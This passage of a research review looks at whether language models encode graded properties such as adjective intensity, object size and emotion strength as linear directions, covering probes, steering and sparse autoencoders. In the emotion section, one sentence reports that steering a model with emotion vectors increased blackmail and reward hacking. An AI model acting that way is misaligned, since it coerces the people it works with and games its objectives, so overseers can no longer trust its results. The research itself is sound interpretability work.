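Lee and colleagues show that these papers use one name for different claims. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction can place all seven. The weak version is that networks represent some features as linear directions. Hardly any result could refute it, because a feature that fails the test may not be one of those features.

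Claims about a single property are easier to test. For intensity, there are four:

| Claim | What it means for intensity | Evidence from the adjective rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difference | *Gorgeous* minus *pretty* points roughly the same way as *awesome* minus *good* | Indirect: a difference from one pair ranks words on other half-scales |
| Reading | A linear function of the vector separates strong adjectives from mild ones | Partial: cosines rank new words within a half-scale |
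| Degree | The further along the direction a word lies, the stronger it is | Order within a half-scale only |
| Steering | Adding the direction makes the model's output more intense | None |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that for gradable properties such as weight, loudness and redness, a vector's position along the property's direction should correlate with how heavy, loud or red something is. The adjective rankings test a weaker form of this claim, because pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the adjectives, not the distances between them. A method that puts *good*, *great* and *awesome* at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 scores the same as one that spaces them evenly.

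According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) proved that shared differences, reading and steering can be unified under a suitable way of measuring angles. But the proof gives little support to the adjective rankings. Like Lee and Kondor's proof about probes, it covers only a model's last layer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method also covers only two-way concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, such as *male* and *female*; intensity has more than two levels.

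To make such claims testable, Lee and colleagues propose that researchers fix the model, the layer, the property and the distribution of inputs. The property y is then linearly represented if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average loss(W h + b, y) ≤ ε

where h is the model's vector and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate. They define use by the model separately, in terms of interventions.

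This definition is too loose for word meaning if the inputs are a few hundred adjectives with one averaged vector each, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labels for so few words. The difference-vector method is a harder test because its direction comes from words other than the ones being tested.

But the method also makes an assumption that isn't part of the hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish the difference between two vectors from the weights used to read out a property. Both are lists of 768 numbers in BERT, but they change differently under a change of coordinates. If a vector h becomes Ah, a difference d becomes Ad, while weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same scores.

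With weights of (1, 1), the vector (2, 3) has a score of 5. Multiplying the first number of every vector by 10 turns (2, 3) into (20, 3), so the weights must become (0.1, 1) to keep the score at 5. A difference of (1, 1) between two vectors would become (10, 1), and using it as weights would give (20, 3) a score of 203.

The difference-vector method uses a difference vector directly as weights, so its rankings depend on the choice of coordinates. The score with the inverse covariance matrix avoids this by converting the difference into proper weights.

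### Size, weight and price

Static embeddings already contain graded properties of things. Semantic projection, a method that Grand and colleagues published in 2022, can order animals by size or danger. It measures positions along a difference, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for occupations, but takes the difference between opposites such as *large* and *small*:

size(animal) = v(animal) · (v(large) − v(small)) / |v(large) − v(small)|

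In an invented example with two numbers per vector, let *large* minus *small* be (1, 0) and *dangerous* minus *safe* be (0, 1). If *cow* is (4, 2) and *wasp* is (1, 4), the same vectors give a different order for each property, with the cow ranked as larger and the wasp as more dangerous.

Semantic projection needs a separate line for each property. The intensity direction is a more ambitious idea because the same direction has to rank words for beauty, temperature and probability.

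In *Do Language Embeddings capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tested whether embeddings contain actual magnitudes, using measurements of objects collected from web pages. They sorted lengths, masses and prices into 12 ranges, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and put each object into a sentence such as "The X is heavy."

They used two linear probes. One learns separate weights for each of the 12 ranges and predicts how likely each range is. The other uses regression to predict the logarithm of the typical value, so it places all objects along a single direction. They also used both probes to compare pairs of objects from a separate dataset, for example to decide whether a person or a fox weighs more. The table gives accuracy. The baseline predicts the same range for every object.

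| Vectors | Range of length, 12 sets of weights | Range of length, single direction | Comparing two objects, single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.24 | – |
| word2vec | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| ELMo | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Because objects vary in length, even a method that drew its answers from the true distribution would score only 0.57. BERT closes about half the gap between the baseline and that score with 12 sets of weights, but does no better than the baseline with a single direction. That single direction still compares two objects correctly more than 70 percent of the time. Order is much easier to read from a direction than magnitude is, and the adjective tests measure only order.

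Word2vec does slightly better than BERT on the comparisons, much as static embeddings came close to BERT on adjectives. When Zhang and colleagues retrained BERT on text with all numbers in scientific notation, its accuracy on the comparisons rose to 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the web measurements themselves. BERT may learn the sizes of things partly from the numbers that appear near their names. Few texts attach a number to *gorgeous*, so a model has to learn intensity from other evidence.

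These models date from 2018 or earlier. Lee and colleagues list the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books as properties that left-to-right models represent linearly. These properties have known values, so researchers can check distances along the direction as well as order.

### Graded preferences between constructions

Some graded properties belong to whole sentences. English speakers can say "She gave the boy the book" or "She gave the book to the boy", and how strongly they prefer one depends on the verb and the other words. Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, tested whether Pythia-1.4B, a left-to-right model with 24 layers, reflects these preferences. They used 5,000 sentence pairs for which people had marked their preference on a slider.

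They sorted the sentences into five tiers by how strongly people preferred one construction over the other. "Maria asked him some questions" is in the top tier, and "Michael took the woman the blanket" is in the bottom tier, where people had little preference. Within each tier, they measured how far apart the vectors for the two constructions were. At nearly every layer, the distance was greatest in the top tier and shrank with each lower tier. The pattern also appeared in other Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

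This result is graded and comes from the kind of model that the adjective studies never examined. But it describes how well two groups of vectors separate, and doesn't involve a direction along which a single sentence could be placed.

The words also differ between the clouds. In the top tier, each cloud contains sentences that people strongly prefer in that cloud's construction, and the two clouds tend to have different verbs and pronouns. In the bottom tier, either construction suits the words, so the clouds probably share more vocabulary. Some of the extra distance in the top tier could therefore come from the words alone. The adjective studies avoid this by putting every word on a half-scale into the same sentences. A similar control here would compare the two versions of each pair, which contain nearly the same words.

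### Emotion: kind and strength

Emotion is the closest modern parallel to adjective intensity, because emotions differ in strength as well as kind. *Annoyed*, *angry* and *furious* could be a half-scale. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with these vectors changed the model's preferences and increased blackmail and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

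These interventions mostly concern which emotion is present. The closest concept to strength is arousal, or how activated a person feels. In the original study, the second-largest pattern of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.66, while the largest correlated at 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. But arousal differs from strength, since grief can be very strong and still leave a person motionless.

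Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the extraction with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B:

1. Have a model write nine short stories for each of the 171 emotions, without naming the emotion.
2. Average the vectors over all the words in an emotion's stories.
3. Remove the directions that account for half of the variation among 40 neutral texts.
4. Find the two main directions of variation among the 171 resulting vectors, and correlate positions along them with people's ratings of the emotion words.

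Each model read stories written by both models. The table shows the correlations at the best layer. Claude's come from a single layer past the middle of the model.

| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

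The valence result replicates well. The arousal result depends on the stories, and its lower correlations may be due to chance. If there were no real relationship, correlations across 171 emotions would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the highest correlation among 31 independent layers would average about 0.16. The correlations above 0.4 are too large to be explained by chance.

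The two models reach similar peaks at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation with valence stays near 0 for the first half of the layers and then rises sharply. In Gemma, it peaks at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories are used, and with Apertus's stories it is close to 0 by layer 18. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changes at that point, so valence may still be present but no longer be the largest source of variation. This read-out can detect only the largest source.

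It also matters whether a direction responds to emotional meaning or only to emotional words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that studies of "emotion circuits" used texts with explicit emotion words, so a circuit might just detect the word *devastated*. The stories without the emotion's name reduce this problem, and *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a dataset with no emotion words. Adjective studies are about the words themselves, so it isn't a flaw if a direction responds to them. But nobody knows whether the intensity direction also responds to a strong description that contains no strong adjective.

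Other work on emotion also mostly uses categories. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found similar emotion directions across eight datasets in several languages, but it used datasets that label texts by kind of emotion. Such labels can't show whether *furious* lies further along a direction than *annoyed*.

### Turning an emotion up

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), Yong, Chang and colleagues varied strength directly. For each of eight emotions, they compared a model's vectors for neutral and emotional answers to the same scenario. They derived an emotion direction v from the differences and added a multiple of it, αv, to the final layer while the model wrote. The table gives emotional strength scores averaged over the eight emotions.

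| Model | No steering | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 |

The score rises at every step in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and emotion. One exception is disgust in Llama, where the score rises from 51.3 to 61.6, falls to 54.2 and then rises to 63.1. So steering along the direction can roughly control how strong the emotion is. The adjective studies don't combine steering with degree in this way.

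The place of the intervention limits what it can show about the model's own use of emotion. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding αv at the final layer changes the score of a possible next token with weight vector u to

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

Every token gets a bonus or penalty that is the same at each step, whatever the text. A larger α makes emotional words more likely without any later layer having to use the direction. The model could therefore produce more emotional text even if none of its layers used emotional strength.

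The published method for finding the direction is also puzzling. Yong and colleagues subtract the average difference for each emotion, then look for the main direction in what is left. Suppose two scenarios for the same emotion give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number represents the emotion and the second the topic. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which removes the emotion. Some of it would remain only if some answers were more emotional than others. Either that variation supplies the direction, or the implementation differs from the description. The intensity direction, by contrast, is the plain average difference, which this step would remove.

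Half-scales would be a useful test of such steering. If α controls the strength of joy, then as it rises the model should move from *pleased* through *happy* to *overjoyed*. If the model only repeats *happy* more often, α has increased how often it uses joyful words but not how intense those words are.

### What newer tools could add

All the directions so far depend on a researcher choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions w, using only a few at a time:

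h ≈ b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Most of the coefficients x are 0 for any given vector. The rest can be any positive number, so a feature can in principle be weak or strong. Lee and colleagues mention one feature for words that begin with *w*, found in a small Pythia model, and another for the Golden Gate Bridge, found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the bridge feature made the model write about the bridge.

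For adjectives, the dictionary could show whether a model has a single intensity feature for all scales, one that activates more strongly from *pretty* to *beautiful* to *gorgeous* and from *good* to *great* to *awesome*. But because the dictionary has to keep the number of active features low, it could miss a shared scale. It might represent *gorgeous* with one dedicated feature instead of combining "beauty" and "high intensity". The model could therefore have an intensity direction even if researchers found no intensity feature. They would still need human rankings to check any feature they did find.

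A relation probe takes two words at once. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, studied six relations, including synonymy, antonymy and hypernymy, with over 6.8 million examples. They build on a score from research on knowledge graphs:

score(a, b) = v(a)ᵀ W v(b)

The matrix W is different for each relation. Cao and colleagues found that words in asymmetric relations, such as hypernymy, occupy fairly distinct regions. They also found that the models encode the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, though better than those of symmetric relations. "Stronger than" is also asymmetric, so the models might encode its properties comparatively well.

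Such a probe could test whether the model's vectors put adjectives in a consistent order, which a cosine can't. The difference-vector method gives each word one number, so its rankings are always consistent, but scores for pairs can form a cycle. For example, if W is chosen so that the score is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, then (1, 0) ranks above (−1, 1), which ranks above (0, −1), which ranks above (1, 0). If a probe trained only on neighbouring adjectives ordered the outer ones correctly, that would be evidence about the model's vectors, because the scoring method doesn't guarantee it. The drawback is that for BERT, W has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, numbers to learn, and the three English datasets have fewer than a thousand pairs.

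Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an explanation of why directions work at all. They model a vector as a sum of fillers bound to roles. In "the actor will see the chef", *actor* fills the role of subject and *chef* that of object. The vector is approximately

h = W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f is a filler, r is its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. They fitted this formula to six models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It explained over 60 percent of the variation in the language models' vectors and over 90 percent in models built to produce sentence vectors. Linear probes that they calculated from the formula, without training a classifier, did about as well as trained ones.

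The formula suggests why one pair of adjectives might be enough to define intensity. Suppose a model stored *gorgeous* as beauty in the role of attribute plus a high value in the role of degree, and *pretty* as beauty plus a low value. Subtracting them would cancel everything but the degree:

v(gorgeous) − v(pretty) = W vec((high − low) ⊗ degree)

*Awesome* minus *good* would give the same result. This is speculation, because Zhang and McCoy treat each word as a single filler and each filler as present or absent. In their version, *good* and *great* are two different fillers with no order between them. One could test the extended version by fitting attribute and degree on some adjectives and then predicting the vectors of others, such as *gorgeous* from *pretty*, *good* and *awesome*.

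### Labels, new words and interventions

Compared with this newer work, the adjective studies have unusually direct labels and a demanding test on new words, but no interventions.

| Study | Source of the graded labels | What is new in the test | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garí Soler and Apidianaki | People ordered the words | Words that did not define the direction | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measurements on web pages | Objects | None |
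| Rakshit and Goldberg | People's preferences on a slider | Nothing: no probe to test | None |
| van der Ben and colleagues | People's ratings of emotion words | Ratings, which did not shape the directions | None |
| Yong and colleagues | A language model's scores | Scenarios, with the same emotions | Adding the direction |

In this kind of test, it matters a great deal whether the words are new to the probe. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier probe for hypernymy in BERT that scored above 0.90 when it had seen one word of each pair in training and below 0.60 when it had seen neither. The intensity direction has to rank *damp*, *moist* and *wet* after being learned from words like *pretty* and *gorgeous*. There is no comparable test for an emotion vector, because it represents one emotion and can't be used to predict anything about the others.

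Not every relation between words has a shared direction. Cao and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 part-whole pairs in Llama 2, which found a common direction only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. This makes the transfer of intensity between scales more informative than it might seem, although word frequency could still explain part of the transfer.

How often two adjectives occur together may also affect how good a direction they give. Lee and colleagues report that relations such as country and capital have a linear form in GPT-J and OLMo when the two words often occur together in the training data, while rarer combinations such as company and chief executive don't. If the same is true of adjectives, *good* and *great* should give a better direction than two words from the same half-scale that rarely occur together. Researchers could check this in OLMo, whose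 training text is public, and then add each direction to the model's vectors to see whether the one that ranks adjectives better also makes the model's descriptions stronger.
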